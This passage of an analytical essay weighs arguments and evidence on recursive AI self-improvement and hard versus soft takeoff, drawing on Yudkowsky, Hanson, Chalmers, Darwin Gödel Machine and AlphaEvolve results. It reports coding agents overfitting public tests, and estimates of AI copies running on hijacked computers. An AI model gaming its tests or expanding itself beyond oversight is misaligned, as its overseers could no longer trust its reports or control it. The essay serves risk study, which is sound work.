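Yudkowsky thought a self-improvement loop would either peter out or explode, and that a soft takeoff would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. This is not convincing as it stands, because the growth rate m can have any value. Capability doubles about every fourteen years if m is 0.05 per year, and about every fourteen hours if m is 0.05 per hour. Feedback determines the shape of the curve but not its time scale. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could calculate the trajectory of a hard takeoff, and without some estimate of m it is hard to see how he could rule out a slow takeoff.

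### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson began his side of the debate, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

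Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

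Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. He proposed that how far one competitor can pull ahead depends partly on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. The reply is partly convincing, because Engelbart's mouse didn't change the brains of the people who designed the next mouse, while an AGI that improved its own reasoning would change the designer. But the reply doesn't show that one system could supply the thousands of small insights by itself, particularly if many of them come from people using the product.

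Hanson's account fits a smooth mindspace, where progress consists of many small improvements. A thousand insights that each raised capability by half a percent would together multiply it by about 147. The argument from smoothness therefore combines Hanson's view that the steps are small with Yudkowsky's view that they happen quickly. It requires one system, or one group of copies, to make these improvements faster than Hanson expects a whole industry to make them.

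The dispute also bears on whether one project would leave the others behind. Hanson listed factors that affect how much competitors differ in quality. One is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Smooth regions are not lumpy, so a rival one step behind is only slightly worse. Leaks of information also reduce the differences, because they let rivals copy the best design. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another and both improve by 5 percent a week. The leader is then about 1.9 times as capable. But if both loops run 100 times as fast, the leader finishes all hundred steps in a week, about twelve weeks before the other starts. Small steps therefore keep rivals close only if the steps are slow or the improvements leak quickly.

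### McDermott's charge of circularity

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's case for a singularity through self-improving AI was circular. It assumes that a mind can understand and improve its own design, which is part of what it has to establish.

Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) by describing a chain of minds in which M1 designs M2, M2 designs M3, and so on. Each mind has to understand the one it designs, but none has to understand itself.

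The chain removes a difficulty. Yampolskiy describes an infinite regress: a system that needs all its memory to model itself has none left to record the result, and any memory it adds becomes part of what it must model. He also suggests that a mind might never be complex enough to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. If a system becomes harder to understand faster than its intelligence grows, it could start with a complete understanding of itself and lose it as it improves. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

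Goertzel's reply is less successful against this second worry. M2 is supposed to be more intelligent than M1, so it may be at least as hard to understand. In a smooth region M2 is also nearly the same design as M1, so if M1 understood M2 completely, it would understand itself almost completely too. The better reply is that M1 doesn't need complete understanding. It only needs to know whether one change helps, and smoothness makes it reasonable to test a single change without a theory of the whole mind. However, this limits M1 to small steps.

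McDermott later made the objection more technical. He required each improved program to solve, in a practical amount of time, every problem of a certain size from a class that computer scientists believe to be extremely hard. This standard is much higher than an intelligence explosion requires, because people can't meet it and a system could far outperform them without meeting it.

### Hall's catch-22

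J. Storrs Hall found a different circularity in stories where an AI becomes superintelligent overnight. As Yampolskiy reports, Hall argued in 2008 that an AI would already need "hyperhuman" ability to start improving itself. A human-level system working alone would be competing with whole industries, so it would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware from a company like Intel than to try to outdo Intel's work.

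A rough calculation suggests that Hall's objection is strong against an overnight takeoff but much weaker against one that takes months. Suppose the necessary research would take 10,000 people a year. To finish it in twelve hours, an AI must do the work of 7.3 million people. It could do that with 7,300 copies, each running at a thousand times human speed. No single copy has to be more able than a person, but the group as a whole is enormously superhuman before any self-improvement starts, which is more or less what Hall said. To finish in six months, the AI must do the work of 20,000 people, which would take 200 copies at a hundred times human speed. That is still a lot to assume, but it is not circular.

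An earlier paper, *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), asked whether any system could improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of programs that were meant to keep learning had stalled at a low level. Hall thought this generalization was too broad. Evolution also searches and then builds on what it finds, which enlarges the space of possibilities, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he inferred that some technique keeps narrowing the search as organisms become more complex. He quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who found it hard to see how genes represent so many interesting changes to an animal as small genetic changes. If minds have a similar representation, it would do much to satisfy the smoothness condition.

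Hall nevertheless concluded that a takeoff would be slower than people imagined. Any learner needs an inductive bias, a set of built-in assumptions that lets it generalize from limited evidence. Strong assumptions make learning faster but also make the learner more likely to get stuck on a local peak, where a lone researcher can spend a career. A scientific community escapes because its members start from different assumptions, some of which turn out to be right. Hall therefore thought that unlimited improvement needs a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist.

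This matters for the reply that an AGI can copy itself. A thousand identical copies would share the same assumptions and might all get stuck in the same place. Varying the copies seems feasible, but in a smooth region slightly different copies should behave similarly, so the variation may have to be large. Another part of Hall's case was his expectation that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs at which AI systems did well.

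Hall also distinguished speed from ability. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. Running 100 times as fast does little to help a system improve itself if it can't recognize a better design or think of one to test.

### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy lists many reasons why self-improvement might stop, including some very distant limits. Physics restricts how much any computer can calculate, and some problems, such as checkers, leave no room for improvement once solved. He accepts that today's systems are probably very far from the upper limits, so a process that eventually stopped could still produce what people would regard as superintelligence.

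His compiler example casts more doubt on the hundred-step calculation. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and one that also makes programs more efficient can process its own code. The first pass might improve it by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, for a total of about 24 percent, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero. The compiler soon runs out of places to apply its fixed set of tricks, so an AGI would have to keep inventing new ones to keep improving itself.

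Several of the limits are formal results, and they are weaker than they look. Matt Mahoney showed that the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program, the length of its shortest description, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rewrites. The first version and the number 100 are enough to specify the hundredth version, and the number adds only about seven bits. Yampolskiy infers that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. But the rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible game, though it would take far too long to run. Chess programs improve mostly by finding good moves sooner, which description length doesn't measure. Mahoney's result also applies to a program working in isolation, not to one that learns from the outside world.

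Yampolskiy offers a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program that can't solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But the same reasoning implies that a child who will one day learn to solve equations can solve them already, which is false. The proof ignores time, while the argument for a hard takeoff is about what a system can do now and how soon it can do more.

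Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, implies that a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness. This is a problem for a program that must prove each rewrite safe or beneficial before adopting it. A system that tests its variants, as in the loop above, doesn't need the proof, but it can't be certain that each rewrite is safe or beneficial, and that uncertainty becomes important over many steps.

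### Testing a mind smarter than the tester

At some point, recursive self-improvement requires a system to judge a mind more intelligent than itself. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that testing intelligence above one's own level "remains unsolved", and that even the science of testing for intelligence above the human range was in its infancy.

An AI can sometimes test a mind more capable than itself, partly because checking is often easier than doing. A person who couldn't find the factors of a large number can multiply them to check them, and a mediocre chess player can see who won a game between stronger players. Smoothness also helps, because the tester has to judge a mind only slightly better than itself. But many of the abilities people care about are hard to check, such as judgement about which research to pursue. Improvements also tend to involve trade-offs. Yampolskiy asks how to compare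 a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and the answer depends on how much weight the tester gives to each game.

If a system improves itself in a hundred small steps and judges each one correctly 99 percent of the time, the chance that it makes no mistakes is about 37 percent. In a smooth region, wrongly adopting one slightly worse design does little damage, and a later test may correct it. Yampolskiy raises a more serious concern about bugs that look harmless, which are hard to detect and may build up over generations until the system fails or starts to misjudge its successors. A fault in the part that does the judging is especially dangerous because it affects every later decision. He cites Hugo de Garis's observation that the system has no higher-level part to judge its top-level structures. Keeping a fixed set of outside tests would help, though the system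 may eventually pass all of them.

### The proportionality thesis

Even if every test works, the system has to stay good at finding the next improvement. Chalmers treats this as a separate assumption, the *proportionality thesis* that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and the first system can design a slightly better one, each system designs a better successor, as Good described, until one is superintelligent.

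A simple formula shows how much work the word "proportionate" does. Set the first AGI's intelligence at 1, and suppose that a system of intelligence I can design one of intelligence

D(I) = 1.05 × I^a

If a = 1, the thesis holds, and intelligence grows 5 percent per generation, reaching 131 after a hundred generations. If a = 0.9, a 10 percent rise in intelligence raises the intelligence of the best design a system can produce by only about 9 percent. This small shortfall is enough to keep intelligence from ever exceeding 1.05^10, or about 1.63. With a = 0.5, the limit is about 1.10. With a = 0.99, the limit is about 131, but intelligence reaches only 22 after a hundred generations.

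Smoothness relates a design to its intelligence, while proportionality relates a system's intelligence to the intelligence of what it can design, so smoothness doesn't determine a. In the terms that *Superintelligence 6* takes from Bostrom, smoothness affects recalcitrance, and proportionality affects how quickly optimization power grows. A system in a smooth region could find improvements by trying random changes, without any design skill, but human engineers could run the same search. The process becomes recursive only if a more intelligent system runs the search better.

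Chalmers considers doubt about the thesis perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and in his 2012 reply to commentators he expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on it. The thesis might fail because of diminishing returns. It might also fail because of what he calls the correlation obstacle, which is that the abilities people want to increase may not go together with the ability to design better systems. For example, a change that makes an AGI better at poker might raise its general score without making it any better at designing its successor.

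A developer could avoid this obstacle by scoring each version only on how well it designs AI, so that the loop selects directly for design ability. As Yampolskiy points out in discussing Chalmers, any other property that correlated with design ability would also increase, so there could even be an "explosion of funniness". The designer's general intelligence might not increase, because it could become a superb AI engineer and remain poor at most other things. But that would not delay a takeoff for long, since such an engineer could presumably build a different system that was good at the rest.

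## Evidence from real AI systems and brains

The values of L in the examples so far were hypothetical. For some families of small neural networks, researchers have measured how much performance changes between neighbouring designs by training every design in the family and comparing each with its neighbours.

### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search is the automated search for better network designs. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained about 423,000 image-recognition networks for *NAS-Bench-101*, a shared test of search methods. The networks have the same outer skeleton and differ only in a small repeated unit called a cell. A cell has at most seven nodes and nine connections, and each node between the cell's input and output performs one of three operations: a large filter, a small filter, or a "pooling" step that keeps the highest value in each patch. They trained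 each network three times at each of four training lengths and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

They measured distance by counting the changes a designer can make, each of which swaps the operation at a node or adds or removes a connection. They then took a long random walk through the space, one change at a time, and calculated how strongly the accuracies of networks a given distance apart were correlated. The correlation was high at short distances and faded into noise at a distance of about six. Six changes is a fairly large distance, because a full description of a cell has only 26 entries (21 possible connections and 5 operations).

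Typical changes lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing a large filter with a small one lowered it by 1.16 percentage points on average, and replacing it with pooling lowered it by 1.99. These averages don't determine L, which depends on the worst change, but they suggest that a search could try most changes without losing much accuracy.

The chance of picking one of the dozen best designs at random was about 1 in 50,000, but 35.4 percent of the space lay within six changes of one. This is close to what the argument for a hard takeoff depends on, since the best designs are rare but small steps can reach them from much of the space. The gain was small, however. The best network scored 94.32 percent, against 93.12 percent for a cell modelled on ResNet, a successful human design. Even after the researchers had trained every network in the space, the best one made only about 17 percent fewer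 errors than the ResNet-like cell.

Other spaces are smoother. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes the same kind of measurement on a space called NAS-Bench-201, with walks of 100,000 steps. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) compares several spaces and reports the lowest correlation between neighbours for NAS-Bench-101 and the highest for NAS-Bench-201 when its networks are learning to classify shrunken photographs from ImageNet. It also notes that this correlation matters a great deal to a method that evolves designs through small changes and not at all to random search.

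However, people built these spaces around designs they already knew worked. Ying and colleagues set the limits on nodes and connections so the space would still contain cells like those in ResNet and Inception, two successful human designs. They also tuned the training settings to suit a sample of networks from the space. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that in a well-designed space, even one randomly chosen network can perform well. In such cases, the people who chose the space have already done much of the searching. A summary from the company Abacus.AI, *local search is state of the art for neural architecture search benchmarks* (2020), adds that existing spaces may be too small or simple to compare search methods properly.

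This bias only partly weakens the evidence for the smoothness condition, because the condition concerns only the region around the first human-level AGI, which would also be a working design. The evidence is much weaker on whether that region extends far enough. Researchers greatly improved language models by moving from recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, to transformers, which process many words at once. A space of only recurrent cells would not have included transformers, however smooth it was.

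### Agents that rewrite their own code

More recent systems search through computer programs, and one of them comes fairly close to recursive self-improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The agent tests its rewrites, whereas Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical system it is named after, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

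It starts with one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A second language model reads the logs of that agent's failures and suggests one new feature. The agent adds the feature to its own code, and the system tests the new version on a coding benchmark. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few working offspring as parents.

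After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in open-source Python projects, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Useful changes included editing a few lines of a file rather than overwriting all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The researchers also tested versions with parts of the method removed. The table shows the results, and its Polyglot scores come from a smaller set of tasks.

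| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress because it had to continue from its latest agent, even when the last change had made that agent worse. Its failure therefore doesn't show that improvement has to pass through worse designs.

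The version that always edited the best agent is a better test, because it never built on a worse design. It still made about two-thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench, so passing through worse designs seems to have helped, but most of the improvement didn't require it. The best agent's own ancestry included two dips, at rounds 4 and 56, where a new agent scored below its parent but led to better ones later. Some of these differences may be noise, since most agents attempted at most 60 tasks, and a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of five or six points. Luck is less likely to explain the full system's whole advantage, because the system averaged 40.7 percent across three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

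Only 51.3 percent of the new agents kept the basic ability to edit code. Almost half of the steps from a working agent therefore caused a sharp drop in ability, and no small value of L could describe this space. Each step added a whole new feature rather than making a single edit, which partly explains the high failure rate. The search still succeeded because it could easily discard broken agents, so in practice a system can improve itself even when the design space is much less smooth than the Lipschitz condition requires.

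The results are also relevant to the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing systems. When the starting agent made every edit, only 32.5 percent of the new agents could still edit code, and the best score was 11 points lower. Improved agents were apparently better at improving agents, but letting them make the edits accounted for only about a third of the total gain.

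The Darwin Gödel Machine was still finding better agents after round 56. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), an essay sceptical of existential risk from AI, that every experiment on self-improvement has shown modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. El Louadi's claim that people still define the search is better supported, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed.

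Other systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a whole. Judging agents by their descendants makes sense if the aim is recursive improvement, because an agent that scores well may still produce weak descendants.

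### The agent's code and the model inside it

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around the agent's language model, not the model itself. This code, often called the scaffold, determines what tools the model has and how it uses them. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because it would take a lot of computation.

They did test what happened when they put other models into the same scaffolds. The table shows the SWE-bench results.

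| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The newer Claude model scored no higher than the older one in the starting scaffold but nearly ten points higher in the evolved one. The same change of scaffold added 40.5 points with one model and 10 with another. Such interactions between components make an NK landscape rugged, and they mean that a scaffold's score with one model is only a limited guide to how it would perform with another. The researchers' conclusion that the improvements carry over to other models is fair for SWE-bench, but the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot added little more than one point with either Claude model.

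Improving a scaffold takes less time than improving a model and probably has different limits. The run on SWE-bench produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or about one every four hours. Testing a change to the model's architecture requires training a model, which can take weeks or months at full size. Small training runs are quicker, but they are useful only if their results predict those of large ones. A better scaffold helps a model use the abilities it has, and the researchers accept that the model limits how far their system can go. A loop that edits only scaffolds could therefore run quickly and still stop well short of superintelligence.

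### AlphaEvolve and the search through programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a pipeline of language models to improve algorithms by changing their code directly (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It works on almost any program that can be tested automatically. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a fast model supplies a wide range of ideas and a more powerful model supplies fewer but better ones.

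Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the code for Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, so that part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a way of scheduling tasks that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, an AI system did speed up the training of its own successors, but only very slightly, and the faster code did not make Gemini any more intelligent.

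If good programs tend to lie near other good programs, a search that builds on its earlier finds should beat one that keeps returning to the start. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares these two approaches on AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems, using an open-source system. The full method, which builds on earlier programs and uses ideas from other programs, did better on every benchmark than a version that repeatedly gave the language model the original program. This suggests that the space of programs is smooth enough to help the search, but the full method also included other search techniques, which may explain some of its advantage.

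The language model makes large changes as well as small ones. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes DeepEvolve, a related system that also draws on outside research, and reports that improvements "often appear as sudden jumps". On a problem about packing circles, the best score rose from 0.389 to 2.981 in four generations. Without the outside research, it reached 2.735 in ten generations. A search with such powerful moves has a large L by definition. It can improve a program in fewer steps, but the program's current score is less useful for predicting the effect of the next move.

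The most detailed evidence on how such searches progress comes from Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. They recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four systems on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. They then used a language model to sort more than 10,000 edits into nine types, and people checked a sample of the labels.

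A typical run made a large gain and then stopped improving. The final program was a median of only six edits away from the starting one in the mathematics problems, and only four in competitive programming. The rest of the hundred rounds mostly went into changes that led nowhere. Progress seems to have come from a few useful steps rather than a hundred small improvements that built on one another.

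The systems' most common edits, adjustments to numerical settings, were not the most useful. Changes to a program's structure were less common, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.55 times those of other edits. For edits that added an outside software library, the ratio was 3.58, although there were only 104 of them.

The researchers then took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs, kept their structure fixed, and tuned their numerical settings with a standard statistical method. With 24 tests per program, the method matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases. It predicts the scores of new settings from those of nearby settings, so its success suggests that the scores varied fairly smoothly with the settings. On these problems, a search seems to make a few jumps to new structures, each of which simpler methods can then improve smoothly by tuning its settings.

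Many of the jumps were repeatable. When the researchers gave a language model the exact prompt that had produced a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again, but the new program typically reached 76 percent of the original score. Breakthroughs were therefore less isolated than the jumps made them appear, because many different programs nearby were also fairly good.

Some of the measured gains were not real improvements. On the programming problems, two of the four systems overfitted at least 30 percent of the time, meaning they improved on the public tests but not on hidden ones. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its hidden score fell by 1,610 rating points. A self-improving AI would face the same danger whenever its tests covered only some of the abilities it needed.

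### A better searcher on the same code

All these results depend on the system doing the search as well as the space it searches. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's performance is closely tied to the language model that suggests its changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) shows how much a better model can improve the results.

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

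A better model found a further 17-fold improvement in the code, which might have looked close to a peak if Opus 4 had been the only searcher. An apparent peak may therefore show only that the searcher can't find any more improvements. This helps the argument for a hard takeoff, because a system that gets stuck might start improving again once it becomes more capable.

The factor of 52 doesn't measure how much faster AI development could go. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. The checks also require the result to stay the same, so the task tests whether an AI can find faster code, not whether it can find a more intelligent design. Anthropic is also reporting on its own products. The comparison between models is still informative, because each started from the same code.

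Most of the evidence from AI development points to small steps. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Anthropic describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Both accounts fit Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of small insights, and they suggest that small changes have long been enough to turn good designs into better ones. They don't show how many changes failed for each one that worked, because a record of progress leaves out the failures.

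### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

People often cite scaling laws as evidence that AI improves smoothly. As developers train a language model with more computation, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) falls along a curve that is roughly

loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Genewein and colleagues say that such laws have predicted improvements very well, at least over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down.

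El Louadi argues that the absence of any sudden bend in these curves counts against an intelligence explosion. This argument is unconvincing because people decided how much computation to use at every point on the curves, so the curves can't show what would happen if a system took over its own improvement.

The curves are not strong evidence for the smoothness condition either. Scaling changes a model's size and amount of training but leaves most of the architecture alone, so it explores only one direction in mindspace. Performance could change smoothly in that direction and sharply in others. The results from neural architecture search are more relevant because it varies the architecture itself, although the networks were tiny.

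A model's abilities might also jump with size even when its loss falls smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did much better. One was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

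Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. The arithmetic tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was correct, so a steady improvement in the accuracy of each digit could look like a jump, as in the earlier example of the twenty-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked gradual. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing harsher scoring rules.

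This explains many of the reported jumps, but perhaps not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's loss falls below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

A jump produced by the scoring rule may still matter in practice. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins a long research project, an AI system whose reliability improves smoothly can suddenly become able to finish one.

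### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and others look to human evolution for evidence because it is the only known case in which human-level general intelligence appeared. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and only about 1.2 percent of the DNA letters differ in the parts of the two genomes that line up. Yet humans can build spacecraft, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as sticks to fish for termites. A small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference in ability.

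How small the genetic change was depends on how we measure it. The 1.2 percent difference between human and chimpanzee DNA amounts to about 35 million letters, not counting stretches that only one of the species has. Most of these differences probably have little or no effect, and nobody knows how many made humans more intelligent. If only ten did, each had a huge effect on average, but with ten thousand, intelligence could have increased quite gradually as the changes accumulated.

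One interpretation is that evolution climbed a steep but continuous slope. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found that it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Such growth may require few mutations, since fewer than two extra rounds of cell division would triple the number of neurons. Fossils also show intermediate stages. Early australopiths had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and *Homo erectus* had brains about twice as large. The gap between the living species looks abrupt partly because the intermediate species have died out. On this interpretation, human and chimpanzee brains differ mostly in size, so the comparison resembles a scaling law.

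Others think there was a real jump. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that a small genetic change gave humans the ability to combine words into an unlimited number of sentences. If this is roughly right, the smoothness condition failed near the start of human-level intelligence, which may be the region that matters for the first AGI. No other ape has learned grammar as children do, which is some evidence for a jump. But the intermediate species are extinct, so nobody can check whether they had a simpler form of language.

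A third explanation is culture. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children did far better on social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. Humans with modern anatomy have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and the brain has changed little since then. Most of the difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer therefore built up outside the genome, as each generation learned from the last.

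Culture can't fully explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn engineering. Some genetic change allowed humans to accumulate knowledge, and culture then multiplied its effect, so the comparison is a poor guide to the slope for AI. Language models learn from human writing, so they already have much of the benefit of human culture and can't gain that part again. They could still gain something from a culture of their own if many copies shared what they learned.

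Christiano has raised a different objection. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so it may have missed easy improvements in that ability. Once the ability began to matter for survival, progress could be fast. AI developers already select their systems for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss easy improvements. They could still have neglected something important, but probably not skill at improving AI code, because Anthropic tests for it with every model it releases.

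## Hardware that speeds up a mind without impairing it

A search that moves in small steps can cause a hard takeoff only if it takes the steps quickly. The hardware condition is that the same system, run on hardware k times faster, gives the same outputs in 1/k of the time. For example, if an AGI needs a week to design and test a new version of itself, then on hardware 1,000 times faster it must reach the same version, with the same test results, in about ten minutes.

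A system fails this condition if it speeds up by less than k or if it gives worse answers. Many AI systems choose among possible answers partly at random, so "the same outputs" requires only that good and bad answers come up as often as before.

Meeting the condition doesn't raise a system's score I, which gives every design the same amount of computation per problem.

### Four kinds of hardware gain

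"More hardware" can mean faster serial speed, more parallel copies, more memory or a larger model. The hardware condition is about serial speed, which is how fast a system completes steps that depend on one another, like the lines of a proof. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that even a 10 percent speed advantage gives a mind more than an extra month of thinking every year.

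Running copies of a mind in parallel adds minds without making any of them faster. Sotala estimates that a mind needing 10^13 operations a second could run about 12,000 copies of itself, each at its usual speed, on a network of 350,000 hijacked personal computers, if each computer were a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012.

More memory lets a system consider more at once. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* puts human working memory at no more than four or five items and predicts that digital minds will have more. A mind given more memory might give better answers than before, but its outputs would then no longer be the same.

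A larger model is a different design, though people often count it as a hardware gain because it needs more hardware. It is another point in mindspace and needs its own training, and how its intelligence changes depends on the smoothness condition. Sotala cites evidence that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. That is a reason to expect larger models to be more intelligent, but it isn't evidence about faster ones.

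In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed midsize computer cluster could think at a much faster serial speed than a human, even with less total computing power than a human brain. This is plausible because a brain gets its computing power from billions of slow neurons working at the same time.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold speed-up

Loosemore and Goertzel separate a system's clock speed from its "depth of thought", the quality of the mechanisms that do its thinking. They base their argument on clock speed because engineers have a long record of speeding up hardware. They expect depth to be harder to improve, and think it may have limits that nobody understands. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and electronic components are far faster, so Loosemore and Goertzel think a brain-like design could run at least a thousand times as fast in silicon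 and copper.

They measure an explosion by its size. Human-level intelligence is 1H, and an explosion takes an AGI to 100H or 1,000H, which they explain as making discoveries and inventions 100 or 1,000 times as fast as humans do. At 1,000H, the next thousand years of science might arrive in one year if experiments kept up. An AGI could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. (This example is slightly generous. A day at that speed is 2.7 years of thinking, and Einstein published special relativity about nine years after he left school, so the AGI would need a little over three days.)

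The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a person could accept it and still expect a soft takeoff. Loosemore and Goertzel set no time limit, and they would call even a century-long climb to 1,000H an explosion of sorts. They say the first AGI might take two months to double its intelligence on ordinary hardware, or five years if it needed an unusual and very expensive supercomputer.

Their scale also counts speed as intelligence, but by the score I, a human-level AGI running a thousand times as fast is still at human level. It becomes far superhuman only if it uses the extra thinking to find better designs, which requires premise 3. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, similarly concedes that merely buying more memory doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, because the system hasn't become better at improving itself. To count, it would have to engineer a faster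 type of memory.

### Sandberg's seven bottlenecks

Loosemore and Goertzel were replying to Sandberg, who had asked on a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware demands, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

On growth and investment, they reply that governments and companies would pay whatever it took once an AGI was close, much as the United States paid for the Apollo programme. They correctly expected that the small number of people investing in AGI in 2011 would grow.

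Their answer on software complexity is that an AGI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware. The argument then depends entirely on the hardware condition. The AGI would also have to do chip research, which they themselves say would require setting up a laboratory and waiting for experiments.

If the first AGI needs a world-class supercomputer, they think people could build perhaps hundreds of such machines in a couple of years, but probably not a million. They accept that this would slow the early stages, and expect cheaper hardware to restore the pace later. This is a serious concession for the hard takeoff argument, since a few slow years after AI reaches human level are enough to make the takeoff soft.

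They aren't worried about bandwidth between AGIs, because research divides into many separate problems and copies would rarely have to wait for one another. Bandwidth might matter more inside a single AGI. If every part of its working memory must connect to every other, a hundred parts need 4,950 connections and two hundred need 19,900, so doubling the memory roughly quadruples the wiring. They grant that this could limit depth of thought but see plenty of room to speed up the signals first.

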